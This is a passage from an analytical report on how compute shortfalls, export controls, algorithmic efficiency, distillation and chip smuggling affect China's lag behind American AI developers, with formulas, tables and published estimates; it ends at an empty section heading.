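In this model, the gap in error peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because both developers get diminishing returns as they approach the minimum error of 1.7. After ten years, the leader's 340,000-fold advantage gives it only a slightly lower error than the follower. But the follower's lag grows throughout, and by then its model is only as good as the one the leader had almost five years earlier.

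Gundlach and colleagues' curve describes how well a model predicts human text, and they are unsure whether the result holds for models that learn by reinforcement or from generated data. They also report that with an older estimate of the exponent, the gap widens for about ten years instead of three. In their evidence from real models, those that are cheap to run have quickly caught up with the best, but the gap among models of a fixed size appears to be constant or growing.

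A year later the three of them and two colleagues showed that whether the gap closes depends on how it is measured (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*). They prove that it always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a limit, it generally closes only if scores grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, an extremely slow rate.

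The length of task that a model can complete grows much faster than its accuracy on each step. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and a model can complete it if it gets every step right in half of its attempts. A model with a 1% error rate per step can manage about 69 steps, and one with a 0.5% error rate can manage about 138, so a difference of half a percentage point doubles the length of the task. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

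As further evidence of diminishing returns, *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that ten times as much compute adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a general test for language models. But the fitted curve levels off near 95%, so the gains may be small because scores have little room left to rise.

Fogelson and colleagues describe compute controls as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling" for tasks where a model only needs to be good enough. Chess engines keep improving, for example, but one running on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion. But when two models compete directly, a slightly better one may still win most of the time.

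The gap can widen at first even on measures where it eventually closes. At the growth rates in *Meek Models*, the leader's spending rises from $1 billion to $10 billion in under two years, while the gap in error keeps growing for more than three years. A Chinese developer that kept pace until runs cost $1 billion, but could spend no more than that, would be about ten months behind when American runs reached $10 billion, and the gap would still be growing. If its number of chips were fixed instead of its budget, it would fall behind faster because it would also miss the gains from better hardware.

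## How a shortfall in compute turns into a delay

Suppose an American developer trains its best model with ten times the effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) of its Chinese rival. How many months the rival is behind depends on both that ratio and how fast each developer's effective compute is growing.

### From a ratio to months

Let R be the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, and let G be the factor by which a developer's effective compute grows in a year. The lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Going back t years divides the leader's effective compute by G^t, so the leader was at the follower's present level when G^t equals R. Solving for t gives

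lag = ln R ÷ ln G(leader)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the result is in years. The catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Its effective compute has to grow by a factor of R, so

catch-up time = ln R ÷ ln G(follower)

Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, a rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave in November 2026. Efficiency is taken to grow threefold a year, a round number close to the 2.83-fold that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites for 2012 to 2023. Multiplying the two gives the leader a G of 15. The table shows the lag in months and the catch-up time for a follower that gains efficiency at the same rate but may add chips more slowly.

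| Ratio R | Lag | Catch-up time, follower's compute grows 5-fold a year | Catch-up time, 3-fold a year | Catch-up time, no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 19 | 37 |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the ratio because effective compute compounds. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it triples in about five months, so each tripling of the ratio adds about five months to the delay. For a ten-month delay to double, the ratio would have to rise from 10 to 100.

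Conversely, tripling the follower's effective compute shortens its lag by about five months, whether the gain comes from smuggled chips, better methods or distillation.

A follower can be on course to reach the leader's present level and still be falling further behind. If the leader has three times as much compute and the follower's hardware doesn't grow, the follower reaches the leader's present level after a year through better methods alone. By then the leader's compute has grown fivefold, to 15 times the follower's.

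### When larger runs add to the delay

If the compute penalty is proportional, larger training runs don't add delay by themselves. Chinese developers who pay three times as much for compute and match American budgets get a third as much compute and lag by five months, whether the American run costs $100 million or $10 billion.

The penalty may also be smaller. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, tentatively estimates that controls have made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. That price difference alone would put them two months behind. The group also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together, the two differences would mean that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute, giving a lag of eight months, most of it due to lower Chinese spending.

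When a follower's compute has a fixed ceiling, its delay grows as the leader's runs get larger. A follower limited to 500,000 H100s can match runs of up to about $2.4 billion. When the leader's run costs $10 billion, the follower is six months behind, and after another year of fivefold growth it is 13 months behind.

If the follower's supply grows, but more slowly than the leader's, the lag increases each year by

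1 − ln G(follower) ÷ ln G(leader)

years. The next table starts from a ratio of 3 and a lag of five months, and gives the position three years later. The leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, and both sides' efficiency grows threefold.

| Constraint on the follower | Yearly growth in its compute | Ratio after three years | Lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional penalty, with matching budgets | 5-fold | 3 | 5 | 5 |
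| Slower growth | 3-fold | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Fixed ceiling | None | 375 | 26 | 65 |

The middle row is closest to the historical record. Using data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest Chinese models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold for models from elsewhere. These figures use the ten largest models at each date. Using only the largest gives 3.1 and 4.2, and a different statistical fit gives 3.5 and 4.3. If efficiency also triples each year on both sides, the lag would grow by one to a little over two months a year across these estimates.

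Training costs have grown 2.4-fold a year according to Cottier and colleagues and 3.5-fold according to Epoch AI's newer estimate, so crossing the disputed range from $1 billion to $10 billion would take roughly two to two and a half years. If American compute kept outgrowing Chinese compute at the same rate, China would fall roughly two to six months further behind over that period. The difference in growth may have widened since the data were collected, because they end before the restrictions on the H20 and the large American purchases of 2025 and 2026.

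Epoch AI also calculated that Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the training compute then used elsewhere, which implies a compute gap of about eightfold. The calculation counts only raw compute, and threefold gains in efficiency would cut the catch-up time to about one year. The corresponding lag is nearly ten months, somewhat more than the seven-month average Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

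The export controls fit more than one row. The think tank RAND argues in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that they make progress harder without blocking it completely, which is a penalty. That penalty can grow if Washington allows exports up to a fixed level of performance, because Chinese buyers stay at that level while American buyers move on to better chips. Performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, so a follower held at that level with the same budget would fall nearly two months further behind each year. This is one reason to take seriously the complaint in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that current controls don't protect America's relative advantage in compute.

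Forecasts that seem to put a ceiling on China's computing power may also describe slower growth. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire writes that China's production of computing power is rising linearly while demand rises exponentially. Even on his aggressive assumptions, the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Yet on those same assumptions, Huawei at least doubles the number of chips it makes each year. If each side had only these chips and used the same share of them for training, China's lag would grow from 13 to 17 months.

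### How well the assumptions hold

The tables assume that both sides use compute equally well. In practice, developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach a given capability, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). A difference that large could cancel any ratio in the first table or make it much worse.

Methods also take time to spread. If the follower learns each new method six months late, its efficiency is lower by a factor of about 1.7, which adds a little over two months to the lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need to run its own training, perhaps for three months.

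The assumption is weakest for a follower with frozen hardware, because a shortage of compute may also slow the search for better methods, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that many of the measured gains depend on scale, so a developer limited to small runs may never get their full benefit. If its efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the follower would take 33 months instead of 12 to catch up from a ratio of 3.

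A follower that mainly learns from the leader also slows down as it catches up, because it has less left to learn. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and also closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month by picking up the leader's knowledge. If the leader stopped, this follower would need 12 months to make up a six-month lag, and the last stretch would depend mostly on its own research. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan took the 6 and 12 months from a scenario and fitted the rest of the model to them, so the result illustrates the mechanism and doesn't measure China's position.

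The formulas hold for any scaling law in which more effective compute gives a more capable model, so diminishing returns don't shorten the delay. A skill that appears suddenly at some level of compute doesn't change the delay either, because the follower still reaches that level one catch-up time after the leader.

However, the time it takes to copy a new approach can have little to do with the ratio of compute. DeepSeek's R1, for example, followed OpenAI's o1 by only four months. Measured lags between models also vary because companies release them at irregular intervals.

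The leader may also slow down. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while OpenAI's computing power quadrupled. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep growing fourfold a year by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but on a simple projection their combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry's capital spending, perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to more than double every year.

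Epoch AI finds that newly sold chip capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the leader's training compute grows only that fast while the follower's still grows threefold, the ratio between them falls from 14 to 8 in three years. The lag is still about 12 months, because the leader, growing more slowly, took longer to build even the smaller advantage. The catch-up time falls from 14 months to 11. A slowdown would therefore stop the lag from growing well before it shortened the lag much.

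### Scott Alexander's estimate

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts America's compute at ten times China's and equates this with a lead of one to two years, or half to one generation of models. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the formula gives a lead of ten months. It gives Alexander's one to two years only if growth is between 3.2-fold and tenfold a year.

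Alexander doesn't derive the estimate, and says this part of his article comes mostly from personal conversations. Counting only raw compute would put the lag near the middle of his range. If American training compute grows fivefold a year, it was a tenth of its present level 17 months ago. But a Chinese developer with a tenth of the American compute today can use today's methods, which American developers didn't have then, so its model should be better than the American models of 17 months ago, and the lag shorter. Alexander himself believes most advances spread quickly between the two countries.

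The lower end of his range is more plausible. Even if efficiency grows only 1.68-fold a year, the figure Amodei's team published in 2020, a tenfold compute gap produces a 13-month lag. A two-year lag would require much slower growth than American developers have had so far, or methods that China could not copy.

Alexander's ratio also compares the two countries' total compute, while the formula uses the ratio of compute used for their best models. The two ratios are equal only if both countries put the same share of their compute into those models. The AI Futures Project gives the United States five times China's compute but puts China only three to six months behind in its scenario, because China concentrates its chips in one national project. The Chinese project has 10% of the world's compute, and the leading American project has 15% to 20%. In the formula, that ratio of 1.5 to 2 gives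 a lag of two to three months.

Alexander also reports projections by the think tank IFP of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, or about twice as much if Washington also allowed the chip sales then under discussion. If the two countries' training runs differed by the same ratios, China would lag by about 15, 10 and 3 months. These ratios cover only new chips, though, and the chips China already owns would make the true ratios less extreme.

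At the other extreme, Alexander estimates that safety rules might add 1% to 2% to the cost of American training runs. That would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold and shorten the American lead by less than three days.

### What would count as a meaningful delay

Gregory Allen of CSIS doubted that even very strict controls could keep the United States more than one or two years ahead, according to Fortune (2025). At 15-fold annual growth, a one-year lead requires 15 times as much compute, and a two-year lead requires 225 times as much. Even the hundredfold American advantage at the top of Lin Junyang's range would give a lead of only 20 months. Anthropic's forecast of a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 therefore depends heavily on its other condition, an end to distillation.

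A few months may matter more if a particular capability is at stake. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can reliably guide a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon. Much of the harm becomes possible once a model can do this, and further improvement adds less. If controls only delay a Chinese developer in reaching that point, their value depends on what others do with the time, for instance whether they prepare defences.

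The date of the threshold also matters. The AI Futures Project expected the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, when China would still be short of chips. It thought China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s instead, because China might by then be making large numbers of its own chips.

Some expect AI systems to speed up AI research, which would make each month of lag a larger gap in capability. In Gan's scenario, it takes 18 months to get from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and half of that progress happens in the last three months. A rival six months behind would have made less than half of that progress when the leader finished.

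The strictest meaning is a permanent gap. If growth rates are constant, the follower eventually reaches any given level of capability, but it never catches up with a leader that grows faster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how a lead in AI could become permanent in practice if it helps a country develop the next systems faster. The country's growth rate would then rise with its lead, and others might find it practically impossible to catch up while that growth continued. The formulas leave out this effect because they assume that growth doesn't depend on who is ahead.

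## Whether better algorithms and imitation can replace compute

A Chinese developer with a tenth of an American rival's compute can match the rival's model only if it gets ten times as much out of each operation. Methods that both companies adopt don't change the ratio between them, so the Chinese developer has to find methods that its rival lacks or learn from the rival's models.

### How fast efficiency improves

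Researchers estimate efficiency gains by comparing how much training compute was needed in different years for models of similar ability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did this for hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, using an equation that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and date. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of almost three each year.

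Such comparisons are harder over long periods because models soon reach the top score on a benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Its main estimate is sixfold a year.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. He fitted lines through the models that reached each level with the least compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

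Anson Ho, who worked on the threefold and sixfold estimates, now gives a best guess of about tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He says he might give a different number on another day.

The last column of the table shows what each rate would mean for a developer that has a tenth of the compute it needs to match an existing model, and never gets more chips.

| Estimate | Part of training covered | Yearly gain (range) | Months to make up a tenfold shortfall |
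|---|---|---|---|
| Equation fitted to models of 2012–2023 | Pre-training, the long first stage | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | 25 |
| Single scale for models and benchmarks | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold (2 to 50) | 15 |
| Ho's best guess | All stages | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 12 |
| Scher's fitted lines | All stages | 16-fold to 60-fold | 7 to 10 |

A follower's lag depends less on the rate of algorithmic progress when the leader keeps adding compute, because the leader benefits from that progress too. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and increases it fivefold a year, the follower is ten months behind when algorithmic efficiency triples each year and five months behind when it grows 60-fold each year.

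The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and stages of training. The lowest covers progress only up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning training improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

Fitted lines also depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold improvement were repeated every month, it would compound to 244-million-fold in a year. After allowing for such problems, Scher's overall guess is a 20-fold improvement a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

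The equation behind the lowest estimate wrongly treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date, and Ho accepts that the error could be large. Any method that relies on benchmarks may also overstate progress if developers train their models to do well on the tests.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that put algorithmic progress at three- to fourfold a year. But one is Amodei's guess and another is based on the falling prices of open models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ho offers a simpler check by comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a general knowledge test, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

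For China, the most important difference is between catching up and moving the frontier. Scher measures how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after someone has achieved it. Many of the recent models that needed the least compute learned partly from the outputs of larger ones, and estimates usually count only the smaller model's compute. A follower can save compute this way only because another developer has already trained the larger model. Threefold a year may therefore be too low an estimate for a follower copying existing abilities, but not for a leader trying to create new ones.

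### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek built V3 as a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model store a great deal while doing little arithmetic per token. An earlier DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters matched Meta's Llama 2 7B using 40% of the compute.

Mixtures of experts need a lot of memory, because every expert has to be available even when idle. They also need fast links between chips, which Nvidia had weakened in the H800. DeepSeek therefore had to solve an engineering problem before it could use the method at this scale.

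V3 also compresses the attention cache, which stores data about earlier tokens that the model uses to produce the next one. A smaller cache saves memory and time, and seems to help mainly when a model generates text. Multi-query attention, an older technique that also shrinks the cache, cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 but left training time almost unchanged, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). Faster generation also speeds up reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out many attempts.

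DeepSeek's third saving came from doing part of the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers. Chips process these numbers faster and move less data, but if developers use them carelessly, rounding errors can disrupt training.

Sanderson and colleagues compare DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse. Llama took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 took on H800s. The comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage over American developers in general, because Meta hadn't used a mixture of experts. Google researchers reported in 2022 that a mixture-of-experts model trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary model doing the same amount of arithmetic per token.

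### What V3's cost shows

The reported $5.6 million is the rent for the final run. It doesn't include salaries, failed or unreleased models, or the experiments that produced the methods. Amodei accepted the number as the cost of the run but noted that outsiders can't fully verify it. They can check the size of the released model but not how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on.

Amodei also thought V3's cost was on trend, and the newer efficiency estimates support this. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million and V3 came nine months later, a factor of two behind on the scaling curve, as Amodei assumed. V3 should then have cost about $6.6 million if efficiency triples each year, or $3.9 million if it grows sixfold. The reported cost lies between these two figures.

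Like DeepSeek, the Chinese company 01.AI reported a low training cost. In late 2024, it said it had trained its Yi-Lightning model for $3 million on a couple of thousand chips. As Hampton notes, the model tied for seventh place with the original GPT-4o on a ranking based on users' votes, but few details about it were public.

These cases are good evidence that Chinese developers can improve their methods as fast as the field as a whole. Keeping that pace stops a compute gap from getting worse. But to cancel a tenfold gap, DeepSeek would have needed to be ten times as efficient as the best American developers at the same date, and V3's cost doesn't suggest that it was. DeepSeek's chief executive didn't think better methods had solved the problem either. He said money had never been an obstacle for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

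### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training can spread an ability widely without removing the leader's advantage. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money invested in training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Export controls make f_h worse for Chinese developers. Better algorithms improve f_a, usually for everyone.

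More efficient training has two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget buys a better model, so the developer with the largest budget can move further ahead.

The access effect can be slow. Grok 4's training run, for example, was about 125 times as large as V3's. A developer that never trains anything larger than V3 would need 4.4 years to reach Grok 4's level if efficiency triples each year, or 2.7 years if it grows sixfold a year. American developers would use the same improvements in their own larger runs during that time.

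Like Fogelson and colleagues, Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up at tasks where a model only needs to be good enough. At other tasks, the leaders have a further advantage because they find many improvements first and increasingly keep them secret. OpenAI published GPT-2's design and training methods in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods spread mainly when employees change jobs or other teams discover them independently. DeepSeek published its methods for V3, so American developers could adopt them while keeping their own secret.

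### Methods that work better at scale

Equal access to a method doesn't guarantee equal benefits, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without important methods invented in the past decade. Most of the methods cut the compute these models needed by less than half, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

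The exception was the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Gundlach's team compared it with its predecessor, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large.

Gundlach's team extended the curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. This is the product of a 352-fold gain from the move to the Transformer, a 3.7-fold gain from a better balance between model size and training data, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. The first two gains depend on scale. In runs of 1e16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

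An invention like the Transformer could therefore widen a compute gap. A follower with a thirtieth of the leader's compute might become six times as efficient while the leader became 26 times as efficient. Measured by how much compute the old method would need to match each of them, the gap would grow from 30-fold to about 120-fold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this effect. The usual assumption is that a model's capability, C, equals A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The alternative is

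C = min(A, T) · T

so that better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If compute is the limiting factor for both developers, C equals T squared, and a tenfold lead in compute becomes a hundredfold lead in capability.

The evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale is suggestive but thin. The LSTM runs in Gundlach's experiments used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 requires extending the curves by five orders of magnitude. The earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found a negligible effect from methods that change how steeply performance improves with scale, but it used published models of widely varying quality, which makes such an effect hard to detect.

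Chinese developers have also long since passed the scales at which the Transformer shows its advantage. V3's run was about 300 times as large as the 2023 level used in the estimate. Scale dependence would hurt them mainly if a future invention worked well only in training runs too large for them, or if they could not test a promising idea at a scale large enough to show its value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods that favor large runs because their own runs kept growing. Developers with few chips have a reason to look for other methods.

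Sanderson and colleagues asked more directly whether progress could continue if compute stopped growing. They added known methods to a standard design and trained language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. In the table, a gain of 2 means the method halves the compute needed, and a gain below 1 means it requires more compute.

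| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (smaller cache) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token consults fewer others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization (keeps signals in a stable range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of tokens) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and faster attention software | 3.48 | 1.80 |

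Sanderson and colleagues say the first two methods depend on compute and the others don't. They conclude that hardware controls can slow progress but can't stop it. Some methods help even tiny models, which supports that conclusion.

Their results also show that this kind of progress may be limited. The combined gain from the methods supposedly independent of compute fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. They classed the two methods they considered most valuable as dependent on compute: the Transformer, with an estimated gain of 20- to 50-fold, and the mixture of experts, with one of 7- to 11-fold. They did not test mixtures of experts themselves.

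Better training data may help a follower more than better model designs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a 2026 experiment that combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 1e19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by about 57% a year, well below the threefold estimate. The experimenters say their figure is lower partly because their runs were too small to benefit from methods that depend on scale.

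Anyone can download these public collections, and filtering text needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model. But the results may not carry over to large models, which can learn from lower-quality text without being overwhelmed by it. The experimenters also think the main value of newer designs was making very large runs possible. And OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on the best data, according to Epoch AI.

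### What distillation can save

To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers, discards the poor ones and trains its own model on the rest. These answers are more useful than ordinary web text because the stronger model has already worked through the problems.

Imitation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with only 3% of the compute, not counting what Google used to train BERT. However, Google had made BERT freely available, so DistilBERT's developers could study its internal probabilities as well as its answers. A Chinese company using a closed American model normally sees only the text.

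A follower can use distillation to approach a stronger model's level more cheaply, but it needs its own research and compute to surpass it. It also has to wait for access to the stronger model, which usually comes with a public release. Collecting the model's answers and training on them takes more time, so even a very efficient follower stays some months behind. If the leader keeps its best models for internal use, the wait is longer.

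### How much Chinese developers rely on it

According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic names distillation as one reason Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier, but several leading Chinese developers deny that it explains their progress. Both sides have a commercial interest in what they say. Developers of closed models can see suspicious patterns in how customers use them, but outsiders can't easily check these developers' claims or tell how much another model learned from the closed models' answers.

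DeepSeek's R1 shows why similar performance alone is poor evidence of copying. OpenAI showed users o1's final answers but hid its reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't have collected that reasoning through the normal product. Amodei thought R1 was probably cheap to produce once DeepSeek had V3, because reasoning training was still new. DeepSeek may still have used o1's answers, but it didn't need to copy the whole method from them.

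By autumn 2026, American developers had made their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation in October, and more developers were hiding their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware cites a report that this had become a problem for DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware also says that the gap between Chinese and American models, estimated at three to six months, could grow to about nine months if the restrictions slow Chinese developers further.

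If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the extra three to six months of lag in that forecast would be roughly equivalent to cutting Chinese developers' effective compute by a factor of two to four. Distillation would account for only part of that loss, because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips at the same time. The forecast is also a journalist's estimate, made before anyone could observe the full effect.

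If distillation saved as much as it did for DistilBERT, a follower could match a $10 billion model with a $300 million run, which needs about 62,000 H100s for 100 days. With a two- to fourfold saving, the follower would need between 520,000 and a million H100s for the same period.

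## How many chips China has, and how far smuggling can add to them

To match a $10 billion model, a Chinese developer might need a large share of all the AI chips available to Chinese companies, even with distillation. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put that total at about 2.8 million H100e in April 2026 (90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about a seventh of the world's stock. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025.

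### Where the chips come from

| Source | H100e | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

ChinaTalk is most confident in the figure for legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings show roughly what they sold in China. Most of these chips are weak. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, but an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's speed on this measure, so together they count as 224,000 H100e. The figure for Chinese-made chips comes largely from company reports, and it's unclear whether those chips perform as well as their makers promise. For smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk ran 200,000 Monte Carlo simulations,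 each drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, and looked at the spread of the results.

Two checks support the rough size of the total. A second ChinaTalk article also estimated about 2.8 million, based on the computing power needed to train and serve China's models. And a reader pointed to an official speech claiming that China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated were inside China, but only about 800,000 if they counted 8-bit operations. ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within a factor of ten.

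Estimates from later in 2026 are higher. In December, Mint reported IFP figures that put rented chips at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips at a further fifth. IFP put the total at 4.6 million H100e, including 1 million rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which relays an October report in the South China Morning Post. The rented share is much lower than ChinaTalk's, but the number of rented chips is almost the same. A fifth of 4.6 million is about 920,000 smuggled H100e, twice ChinaTalk's figure.

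Part of the difference comes from dates, since ChinaTalk's smuggling figure ends in 2025 and its counts for several small Chinese chipmakers end in June of that year. But IFP's figures also leave about 2.7 million H100e for legal imports and Chinese-made chips together, twice as many as ChinaTalk counted. China was blocking imports of the H200, so most of that increase probably comes from Chinese-made chips. Either factories made many more in 2026, or IFP credits each chip with more computing power.

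ChinaTalk has also raised its estimate. In November, its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply, and counted 1.2 million H100e of rented chips in clusters suitable for frontier work. These figures imply a total supply of at least 6 million H100e.

The smuggled share also depends on whether the total includes rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates that chips equivalent to 452,000 H100s were smuggled, which is 16% of everything Chinese companies can use but 25% of the chips inside China. Epoch AI leaves out rented chips and estimates more smuggling, so it puts the share at about a third.

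### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates of this total, one based on chips diverted from legitimate supply chains outside China and the other on chips reaching buyers inside China.

The first estimate is based on allegations of diversion in indictments and news reports covering 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Almost nine tenths of this comes from two cases, Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000 H100e). Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 in its data centres. The other ten cases range from six A100s to about 10,000 H100s.

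Some allegations may be false, and some of the diverted chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, and then reduces the total by about a fifth. But journalists and prosecutors also miss much of the trade. Epoch AI assumes that they detect about a quarter of it, so it multiplies the result by roughly four. Taking the middle of each range gives

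(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's simulation, which uses the full ranges, gives a median of 530,000. The detection rate matters most. Epoch AI based it partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers 10% to 80% plausible. In the calculation above, 10% would give 1.5 million H100e and 80% would give 190,000.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Newspapers had reported between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI allows for 38 to 150, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or roughly 120,000 chips a year. Some Chinese companies arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes sellers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the figure to about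 145,000. A few very large sellers could raise the total much further. For the months of 2025 when Washington banned the H20, Epoch AI allows for sellers with sales of up to 40,000 chips a year, because the Financial Times had reported one with almost $400 million in sales. This method gives 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because it rests on specific cases. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale estimate, because both simulations produce a few very high values and averaging them pulls the median up. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two estimates are independent. They are not entirely independent, because the sellers that the Financial Times described may have got some of their servers through the alleged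 Supermicro scheme, so the published range is probably too narrow.

### Other estimates and later evidence

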